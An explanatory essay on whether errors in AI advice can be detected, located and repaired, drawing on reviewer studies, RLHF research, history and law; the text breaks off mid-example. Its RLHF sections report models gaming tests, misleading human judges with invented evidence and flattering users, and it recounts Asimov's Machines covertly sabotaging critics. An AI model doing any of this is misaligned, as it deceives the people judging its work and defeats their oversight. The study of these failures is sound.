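# Can a machine trusted for advice be wrong without anyone being able to detect or repair the error?

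## The problem of advice that nobody can check

AI systems now advise people on medicine, law, money and public policy, and the people who ask often cannot follow the reasoning behind the answer. Some of that advice is wrong. Whether anyone can detect an error depends on the kind of error, how much effort checking takes and who does the checking, and people may not be able to repair an error even after they find it. Writers on computing began raising this problem around 1950, before any machine could give such advice. It is now a practical problem for developers, who train AI systems partly on people's approval of their answers and so need people who can tell good answers from bad.

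### Four cases

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman has had surgery for early breast cancer. An AI system reads her records, her scans and her tumour's genetic profile, and advises her oncologist to leave out chemotherapy and prescribe ten years of tamoxifen, a drug that blocks the effect of oestrogen. The oncologist is the overseer, meaning the person or system responsible for deciding whether to accept the machine's advice.

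Some errors in such a treatment plan would show in the outcome. If the plan sets a dose far too high, the patient falls ill within days and a blood test shows the cause. But the error is found only after it has done harm, and only because the outcome was quick and unambiguous. A relapse six years later would be weak evidence of an error, since some patients relapse even after good advice.

Affordable checking catches other errors before anyone acts. Suppose the patient also takes paroxetine, an antidepressant that interferes with the body's conversion of tamoxifen into its active form. If the plan ignores this, a pharmacist with a reference table can spot the clash in minutes, with no idea of how the system arrived at its advice. (Whether a busy reviewer actually does spot it is a separate matter, and studies of human reviewers give reason for doubt.)

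Only an equally capable system could find some errors. The advice against chemotherapy may come from a pattern across thousands of gene readings and millions of patient histories, and the system may have given some of those readings the wrong weight. No oncologist could redo that calculation, but a second system of similar power could. If it reached a different answer, the oncologist would have to choose between two opaque recommendations.

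The error may be impossible for anyone to find. Perhaps chemotherapy would have given this patient eight more years. She cannot live both with and without it to compare the outcomes, her tumour may be too unusual for any comparison group, and all the existing records may share a flaw that would carry over to every system trained on them.

An error can move from one of these cases to another with enough time and money. A large clinical trial might produce outcomes that clearly show an error nobody can find today, but they would come ten years too late to help this patient.

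### Detection, location, repair and confirmation

Fixing an error takes four steps, and detecting it is only the first. Detection means discovering that an error exists, as when the hospital notices that patients who skipped chemotherapy on the system's advice relapse more often than they should. Location means tracing the error to its cause, which could be a laboratory that mislabelled samples, a bad weighting inside the system, or oncologists who quietly altered the treatment plans. Repair means changing the cause. Confirmation means showing that the change works for patients other than those whose cases revealed the error, and that it has broken nothing else.

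A hospital can manage some of these steps without the others. It can repair a fault without locating it by going back to last year's version of the system, or it can locate a fault and have no means of removing it. Confirmation is the easiest step to skip. It may well also be the hardest, because it requires the ability to judge the advice, and the error got through because that ability was missing.

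### Why a good track record does not settle it

The natural response is to look at how often the system has been right. Suppose it has made 1,000 recommendations. The hospital can score 700 of them against a clear outcome, and 98 per cent of those were correct. For the other 300, no outcome will ever settle the matter. Overall accuracy is then

0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × *a*

where *a* is the accuracy on the 300 unscored recommendations. Nothing in the record fixes *a*. If it is 0, the system is right 68.6 per cent of the time overall; if it is 1, the figure is 98.6 per cent. Collecting more scored cases pins down the 98 per cent more exactly and leaves *a* where it was.

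Generalizing from the scored cases to the unscored ones requires an argument that the two groups are alike in whatever makes the system go wrong, and there are reasons to expect that they are not. Questions with quick, clear outcomes tend to be more common and simpler. Developers can also correct the system on these questions, so its errors will have become rarest where people can see them. The record is still useful, because a system that failed on the scorable questions would deserve no trust on the rest, and if the same internal calculation produces both sets of answers, success on one is some evidence about the other. It is hard to say how much evidence, and a longer record of the same kind does not help to determine this.

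### Early statements of the problem

One of the fullest early treatments is a short story, "The Evitable Conflict", which closes *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950). In 2052, four computers called the Machines, one for each region, direct the world's economy. Small things have started to go wrong, such as World Steel producing 20,000 long tons too much and the Mexican Canal running two months late. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, asks the Machines' makers to check them. The makers' research director replies that no human could, because mathematicians had spent years designing one artificial brain, then used it to calculate a more complicated one, and so on through ten steps.

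Byerley finds no other way to check the steel decision. He has the decision and its actual results put to the Machine itself, which answers, "The matter admits of no explanation." Comparing the four Machines would not help, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin points out, because each takes the others' results as correct data, so a fault in one would spread to all of them. Bad input looks unlikely. A regional official explains that the Machines reject any figure that conflicts with the rest of their data, such as an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa. But he also says that this is the only test anyone has for a wrong datum, so data that was subtly wrong but consistent throughout would pass, though he thinks this is almost impossible to bring about. The engineer in charge of the canal swears that the Machine gave him different figures the first time, but his superior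 believes he just doesn't want to blame himself.

So Byerley can detect that something is wrong, but very little else. He blames the Society for Humanity, an anti-Machine group whose members he suspects of ignoring the Machines' instructions. He is about to have it outlawed when Calvin suggests that the Machines are causing the losses on purpose, to ease out people who threaten them and therefore, by the Machines' reasoning, threaten humanity. If Calvin is right, Byerley's repair would have been aimed at the wrong party. She admits she is guessing, and no one in the story can confirm the guess.

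In Asimov's story, waste in the Eastern region has risen from around a thousandth of one per cent of output to just under a tenth. The official there attributes the rise to the industry's growing complexity, which would be an equally sensible explanation if the Machine were failing. It is also unclear what counts as an error. The steel figure was wrong as an answer to the question people had asked, but possibly right for the purpose the Machines were serving. Calvin concedes that people do not know what the ultimate good of humanity requires, so they have no standard for judging the Machines' answers.

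Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made the case without robots ten years later in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He granted that people can perhaps understand any machine they build, sooner or later. But machines work faster than people, so criticism of a machine "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient has sound muscles but cannot stand because he has no sense of where his limbs are. Similarly, an operator may be able to switch a machine off but lack the information needed to know when to do it.

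Wiener's evidence came from programs that played checkers. Such a program periodically reviewed past games and adjusted the weight it gave each feature of a position, and after 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat the person who had written it. By then its designer no longer knew many of the steps by which it reached a move. Speed matters less for advice than for the automatic control that worried Wiener, since an oncologist can wait a week before acting on a treatment plan. But the delay only helps if the oncologist can understand the plan in that time, and Wiener thought such understanding might take years or generations.

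Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the best-known checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces a passage in which he insists that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out only what people put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He argues that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set.

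This is a good answer to anyone who thinks machines have wills of their own, but it does not really address the point about understanding. People can write rules without knowing what follows from them, as when a program beats its own author at checkers. Two decades later, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and cited the large contribution that computers had made to human progress. He was arguing from a track record that consisted mostly of programs people had written line by line.

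Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought Wiener's prediction had already come true even for programs of that kind. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) describes the large military and government systems of the day, which teams had patched together over many years. By the time such a system came into use, most of its programmers had left, and no person or small team understood it. He argued that decisions therefore came to depend on rules that nobody knew explicitly, and that these rules became "immune to change", because altering a system that nobody understands will probably stop it working. Users may therefore know that a system is faulty and still be unable to repair it.

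Weizenbaum did not think this was true of all programs. Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics, was based on stated theory, so a user who rejected one of its results was (bugs aside) disagreeing with a specific piece of mathematics and could argue the point. The patchwork systems had no theory to dispute. His argument did not assume that computers would stay stupid. *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976) quotes his book of that year, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, where he wrote that he could see no limit in principle to a computer's intelligence. He was worried partly about dependence. In a passage from the book quoted in Rough Type's *Eliza’s world*, he warns that bringing computers into a complex human activity may be "an irreversible commitment", because the activity becomes organised around the machine until nobody can remove it.

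Weizenbaum's student Ronni Rosenberg observed in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980) that people who rely on a large system must either redo its work or accept its output uncritically. She also argued that incomprehensibility depends on the person and the purpose. An airline reservation system, for example, can be clear to the clerk who uses it daily but baffling to the analyst who has to modify it. Similarly, a pharmacist can check the drug interaction in the treatment plan but not the genetics.

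### How approval trains a language model

The programmers of Weizenbaum's patchworks might in principle have come back and explained their parts, but nobody wrote the rules of a language model, the kind of system behind today's AI advisers. A language model is a program that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute how likely each possible next fragment of text is. Developers first set the weights by having the model predict the next fragment across an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting the weights slightly after each prediction to make the actual continuation more probable. The resulting model can continue any text, whether it gives good advice or bad.

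To make it helpful, developers then train it on approval. In the standard method the model writes two answers to the same question and a human rater picks the better one. From many such choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r*, fitted so that

probability that the rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If one answer scores two points above another, raters should prefer it about 88 per cent of the time. The language model then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In a common variant, another AI model replaces the rater. For some questions developers don't need a rater at all, because they already know the answer to a sum or have tests that a piece of code must pass.

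That last possibility depends on ground truth, the correct answer as known independently of both the machine and its checker. A judge is a person or model that assesses whether an answer is right, usually without access to the ground truth. Raters and reward models are judges in this sense, and their assessments are opinions about correctness.

The difference matters because training acts on the judge's opinion. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, and the judge rejects 20 of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. If training removed every answer the judge rejects, 80 would remain, 10 of them wrong. The error rate would fall from 30 per cent to 12.5, but the judge would now find no errors, because it accepts the 10 wrong answers that remain. Real training makes rejected answers less likely rather than removing them all, but it also tends to leave the errors the judge accepts.

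Training on human ratings can also make the problem worse. If raters tend to prefer a confident treatment plan with plenty of references, training will produce confidence and references whether or not the plan is sound. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Another example is a coding model that alters the tests instead of fixing the program. Wiener described the same problem in 1960, when he imagined a machine that learned strategy from a war game whose rules did not match what the country wanted. He wrote that the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

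All of this gets harder as models improve, because the raters do not improve with them. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let an overseer supervise a system more capable than itself. Some give the overseer help from other machines, and a more ambitious proposal would leave the repair of advanced systems to other advanced systems. To test a method, researchers usually pick questions whose answers they know, withhold the answers from the overseer, and count how often the overseer gets them right. They can run this test only on questions that somebody can score, so the difficulty with the hospital's 300 unscored recommendations remains.

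## Why people miss errors in the advice they review

The usual safeguard against bad AI advice is to have a person review it before anyone acts on it. Reviewers do catch errors, but when researchers plant errors in the advice, reviewers, including experts, miss a large share of them and often feel confident while doing so. Some causes lie in the reviewer, and others in how developers train the machine or how institutions respond to complaints.

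### No later feedback

People get better at judging when they find out which of their judgements were wrong. A weather forecaster finds out the next morning, but the oncologist in the tamoxifen case may never find out, because accepting a bad treatment plan feels the same as accepting a good one. A reviewer can therefore gain years of experience without getting better at spotting the errors that matter.

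In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what reviewers do when nothing signals an error. They had 36 programmers each complete six short tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made an automatic check fail, and in two it had a silent defect that passed the check. The participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. In one task, for example, the code ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

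The programmers missed 43 of the 71 silent defects for which there were usable results. In 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the code 4 or 5 out of 5, and they were almost as confident in code whose defects they had missed as in code they had fixed. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more checking than the researchers required, so laziness explains little of this. The checks were often too general to reveal the defect. In five cases a participant ran a test that did reveal it and looked at the result, but did not realise what it meant.

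Feedback seems to have helped. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. Their checks were better aimed, though no more frequent. Some of the improvement may just be practice, and their confidence hardly changed. An obvious failure also seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, and only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though this last figure is based on six people.

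Reviewers of real advice seldom get a list of the errors they missed. For the hospital's 300 unscored recommendations, nobody could write one.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation, and it can be very strong in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46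 per cent. The AI product was not real, so the experiment measures how people respond to apparent AI advice, not how any actual tool performs.

A machine that starts out reliable and then breaks down is a harder test. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) reports a randomised trial in which 48 physicians classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system gave a recommendation for each sound, and the researchers had edited the recommendations so that 90 per cent were right in the first block of ten, 60 per cent in the second, 50 per cent in the third and none in the fourth. They had told the physicians that the system was 96 per cent accurate in validation.

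The participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Since there were only two possible answers and every recommendation in the last block was wrong, they must have followed about 42 per cent of them. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

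Half of the participants had to give their own classification before they saw the machine's. This technique, known as cognitive forcing, is meant to stop people from anchoring on the machine's answer. It did not help, and in the last block this group did worse than the other, at 52 per cent against 65. Their unaided classifications stayed about as accurate throughout, so they could still tell normal hearts from abnormal ones. But they abandoned some of their right answers after seeing the machine's. Their confidence in their unaided classifications also fell as the machine got worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants took disagreeing with the machine as a sign that they themselves were doing badly.

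These results have limitations. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the findings. All participants completed the four blocks in the same order, and in the last block the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, so it is unclear how much of the final drop came from the bad recommendations. Physicians in a clinic would know more about the patient, but they would also be busier, and most real faults are subtler than one that makes every answer wrong.

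### How an average hides lost corrections

A reviewer who gets 62 per cent of questions right may be very useful or completely useless. It depends on which questions, because a reviewer only adds something where the machine is wrong. It is therefore better to measure accuracy conditional on the machine's answer. Let *q*₀ be the share of questions that the reviewer gets right among those the machine gets wrong, and *q*₁ the share that the reviewer gets right among those the machine gets right. If the machine is right on a share *a* of all questions, the reviewer's overall accuracy is

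*a* × *q*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *q*₀

A fall in *q*₀ can disappear from this sum if *q*₁ rises at the same time.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether a model was lying or whether a plan of action was unsafe. In one condition the raters worked without help, and in another they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models, in random order and each with a short rationale. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's.

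People's overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5 per cent without help to 61.7 per cent with it. But their accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent on the questions Sonnet got wrong, and rose by 7.3 percentage points on those it got right. Sonnet was right 65.3 per cent of the time, so for every 1,000 questions, the numbers of right answers people gave are roughly as follows.

| Reviewer | Sonnet right (653 questions) | Sonnet wrong (347 questions) | All 1,000 |
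|---|---|---|---|
| Committee without help | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| Committee with candidate answers | 546 | 71 | 617 |
| Someone who accepts every answer | 653 | 0 | 653 |

When the committees could see the candidate answers, they made 56 fewer corrections and agreed 48 more times with answers that were already correct. The hypothetical reviewer in the last row never catches an error but has the best average.

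Another form of help raised overall accuracy, but people corrected fewer of the machine's errors. Google's Gemini split each question into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5 per cent, but on questions that Gemini got wrong it fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96 per cent of the parts, which left raters little to do. Unaided committees correctly judged 89.7 per cent of the detailed plans that were unsafe, compared with 81.2 per cent with Sonnet's help and 84.9 per cent with Gemini's.

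Shi and colleagues call their comparison observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also judged whether a model was wrong by the answers it gave on its own, which were not always the answers the raters saw. On some factual questions, the models could search the web when answering on their own but not when producing the answers shown to raters. These limitations are serious, and the exact size of the loss is uncertain. But the loss appeared with both forms of help, and it is what automation bias would produce.

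The loss matters because people are useful checkers partly because their mistakes differ from a machine's. Two checkers have correlated errors when they go wrong on the same cases more often than they would by chance, and the stronger the correlation, the fewer of each other's mistakes they can catch. The correlation between the errors of unaided committees and those of a model was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini.

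### Confirmation bias

Making reviewers do their own research is a less effective remedy than one might expect, because people tend to favour information that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias).

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into or out of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, then read an answer from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model that was right on 75 per cent of these questions, and estimated again. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave a final estimate.

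When GPT-4 was wrong, reading its answer made participants more confident in it, and doing the research made them more confident still. The research had some value, because it shifted them towards GPT-4's answer less when that answer was wrong than when it was right. By the end they were right on about 74 per cent of the questions, roughly what they would have scored by accepting every answer.

Some increase in confidence is reasonable for a person who looks for problems and finds none. But it should be small if the search would probably have missed the problem anyway, and the people who do find it should pull the average down. Suppose that 100 people are each 75 per cent sure of an answer that is actually wrong. Their research would never contradict a right answer, and it exposes this wrong one to 20 of them. Those 20 drop to zero. The other 80 should rise only to

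0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 79 per cent

and average confidence should fall to about 63 per cent. In the experiment average confidence in wrong answers went up, which suggests that participants gave too much weight to not finding anything. Their own explanations point the same way. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right.

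Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but they did no better than the others. When the answer was wrong, specialists thought that only 39 per cent of the questions would lead a non-expert towards the truth.

The same researchers re-examined an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model outscored both unaided people and the model alone. On the factual questions, participants who exchanged fewer messages with the model were more often right. This could partly be because easy questions need less discussion. But it is also consistent with people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model, a strategy that gives them no protection against the model's errors once the model's knowledge exceeds theirs.

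Recchia and colleagues tested laypeople with simple kinds of help, so their results do not show whether experts would do better or whether hearing two machines argue opposite sides would help people judge better.

### Fatigue and lost skill

Review takes longer per error caught as machines improve. If a system gives bad advice once in every 200 cases and a proper check takes 15 minutes, a reviewer needs 50 hours to catch one error. Few people can stay alert for that long with nothing to find. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking the system's work at first, then handing the task over after seeing that it did a good job. This is often sensible, particularly when little is at stake, but it means people check least when a system has recently been reliable. The physicians' trial showed how badly that can go if the system then changes.

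AI agents make things worse by repeatedly asking for permission as they work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. They argue that oversight also weakens the skills it depends on. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as a machine does more, and so become less able to step in when it fails. An oncologist who has spent ten years approving treatment plans, for example, may no longer be able to draw one up.

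Direct evidence of lost skill is still fairly thin, and much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite is self-reported. In medicine, Schlicker and colleagues cite an observational study of endoscopists by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) as evidence that long use of AI can erode the ability to diagnose without it. The evidence that skill matters for catching errors is clearer. In the programming experiment, the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17 per cent, though these groups were small. Experience with AI agents showed no association with success, so familiarity with the tool does not seem to make up for not knowing the subject.

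Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, having them practise without the machine, and adding pauses to the software so that people stop and think. Rotation and practice sound sensible, but one kind of pause, making physicians commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, did not help them.

### Training for approval

All the causes so far would apply even if a machine's errors were random. But training on approval tends to leave the errors that the judge accepts, as in the earlier example of the 100 answers, so a reviewer can check just as carefully as before and still miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

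Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training models on human approval. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs, and asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after the training. The judges had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The main measure was the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted as right.

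After training, judges approved the answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, though the answers were hardly more accurate. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers that the judges approved rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with a reward model built for this task, and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with one built from the preferences of ordinary chatbot users. On the programs it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. The judges spent as long on the stories as before and slightly longer on the programs, so they were not trying less hard.

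After training, the errors were harder to notice. Before it, a model defending a wrong answer might start by arguing for one option and end up arguing for the other. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and it supported them with more convincing invented evidence. Wrong programs, which had usually failed the first test a judge tried, now often passed all of the judge's tests. They were also more tangled and so harder to read. One such program passed every test the judge thought of but only 27 per cent of the full set, compared with 58 per cent for the untrained model's version.

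This result has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories to less than a tenth of their typical length before passing them to the language model. In 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model had no basis for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer language model, accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward hacking disappeared.

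Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human judges. The cuts to the text also do not explain everything. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. For programming, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, which is less drastic than the cuts to the stories, and nobody has shown that correcting this would remove the effect. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that the missing information was deliberate, because real reviewers also lack time and information.

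The criticism makes the 2024 figures poor evidence about ordinary training, in which developers would try to give the model and its judge what they need. But a judge without the relevant information is the case that matters for advice nobody can check. Together, the two pieces of work suggest that the effect of training a model on approval depends heavily on whether the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. Giving correct answers may be the easiest way to win approval from a judge that can, but otherwise nothing in the training favours them.

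Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users rather than paid raters. This fits more recent work summarised by Mitchell and colleagues, which found that AI models that flatter their users agree with them more often than other people would, and that users prefer and trust these models more. Sharma and colleagues studied real conversations with Claude and found some in which users' beliefs had drifted further from reality. The users rated those conversations favourably, so training on such ratings would produce more such conversations. Training against machine judges creates a similar incentive, since those judges also have blind spots.

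### Disagreement does not show who is wrong

It would also be a mistake for reviewers to trust themselves more and treat every disagreement with the machine as a likely machine error. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics, along with the specialists' own solutions, and gave the problems to several AI systems. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several of them wrong. When the researchers went back to the specialists, some of the human solutions turned out to contain subtle errors, and in each of these cases the corrected solution matched the machine's. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

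The researchers could settle these disagreements because each problem had a definite answer and the specialists could recheck their own calculations. But anyone had a reason to recheck only where the two answers differed. If Astra and a specialist had made the same mistake, Astra's answer would have been marked correct and nobody would have noticed the error.

In Shi and colleagues' study, the unaided committee was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of the questions. On another 15.5 per cent, Sonnet was right and the committee wrong, so always siding with the humans would have meant rejecting a correct answer. When exactly one of them was right, it was the committee 45 per cent of the time. Someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0 per cent, well above either alone. Shi and colleagues tried to approach that score with rules based on how confident the raters and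 the models were. Across 260 combinations of dataset, measure of confidence and form of help, even the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources.

### How institutions can shut out correction

A person who notices an error still has to persuade somebody with the power to correct it. The best-known failure of this kind involved no AI. From 1999 the British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon showed shortfalls that many sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, could not explain. The Post Office insisted that the system was sound and treated the shortfalls as money the sub-postmasters owed or had stolen. By 2015 more than 900 people had been convicted, most of them in cases the Post Office itself had prosecuted.

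The sub-postmasters could see that Horizon's figures did not match their cash, but they could not locate the error because Fujitsu held the records of known faults and the detailed transaction data. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024, 25 years after the Post Office introduced Horizon.

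The law of evidence made it harder for defendants to challenge Horizon. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament then repealed that rule, and the courts returned to an older presumption that a machine works properly unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Defendants therefore had to produce evidence of a fault in a system that only the other side could inspect. The presumption still applied in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it.

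The presumption is reasonable for a clock or a speedometer, because these usually fail in obvious ways and anyone can compare one with another. It is much less reasonable for large software systems, where a fault may affect a few branches on a few days and leave millions of other transactions correct. A good overall record then counts against the person who has found a real error. It would also count against a patient who questioned a treatment plan from a system with 98 per cent accuracy on its scored cases.

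### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for signs of malfunction, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

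These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 14 is more realistic than a rule that simply requires a human in the loop, because it names automation bias and requires that people be able to overrule the machine. But the physicians in the heart-sound trial could overrule the machine, and they still followed many of its wrong recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules specify what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it. Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum share of wrong outputs that an overseer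 must catch.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for a person working with a machine. Together they should do better than the machine alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Participants in their study did not meet the first standard when the machine was 90 per cent reliable, and did not meet the second when it was 60 per cent reliable or less.

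## Checking an answer without following the reasoning

The reviewers in those studies needed much the same knowledge to judge each answer as to produce it. Some answers take less knowledge to check than to produce. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute, including people who could never have solved it, and it doesn't matter who or what solved it, or how. When advice can be checked this way, an overseer can have excellent grounds for accepting it even if nobody understands the system that gave it.

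### Is checking easier than producing?

Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's work on making AI systems behave as people intend (alignment), argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that checking work is generally easier than doing it. His formal example is that most computer scientists believe P, roughly the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, is smaller than NP, the class whose solutions it can check quickly. He also points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play, buyers can compare phones they could not build, and employers can assess work in far less time than it takes to do. He thinks even academic review fits the pattern. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet when the conference tested its review process, committees agreed on whether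 to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time.

The NeurIPS figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of papers, so two committees deciding at random would agree on about 60 per cent of them. Committees can also agree because the same flawed result impressed them both.

The formal example has limits too. P ≠ NP was still unproved in late November 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI had each just proved VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations built from addition and multiplication. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle Leike's claim. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* points out that NP consists of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so examples from it are bound to support the intuition.

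Outside NP, checking an answer can be harder than producing one. Anyone can write a one-line program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. An overseer can partly avoid this problem by refusing any program that does not obviously stop and asking for another. Checking is then easy again, but the overseer turns away some good answers. This only works if some acceptable answer is easy to check, and for many things people want from advice, none may be. At least one formal result on Leike's side does not depend on P and NP. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2018), in *Program analysis is harder than verification*, conclude that finding true statements about how a program behaves is harder than checking statements that somebody else has supplied.

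Leike lists several exceptions himself. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't check the contents without a laboratory, so many products don't contain what their labels claim. If a reviewer is afraid to run a piece of code, rewriting it may be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. Answers designed to deceive may also be much harder to check than honest ones, and inspection cannot detect some faults planted in AI models.

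He hoped that machines could narrow the gap. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gives the example of a second model that points to a line of code and an input on which it fails. A person can confirm such a bug far more easily than find it. OpenAI later applied this idea, using a model to comment on every change to its internal code. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reports that developers mostly like the comments but that confirming one can be hard. Several times she thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and found only after an hour of investigating that the model was right.

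The advantage may also shrink as advisers improve. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 language models as checkers across 12 sets of questions and found that they caught weak models' errors more easily than strong models' errors. Those checkers had to read and judge the reasoning, which the methods below don't require.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026 an AI system found an answer that people had failed to find for years, and outsiders could confirm it almost at once. Much of the cryptography that protects websites relies on mathematical objects called elliptic curves, and the most widely used ones come from a US standard published in 2000. A public recipe derives each of these curves from a "seed", a 160-bit number. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation. Some people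 suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

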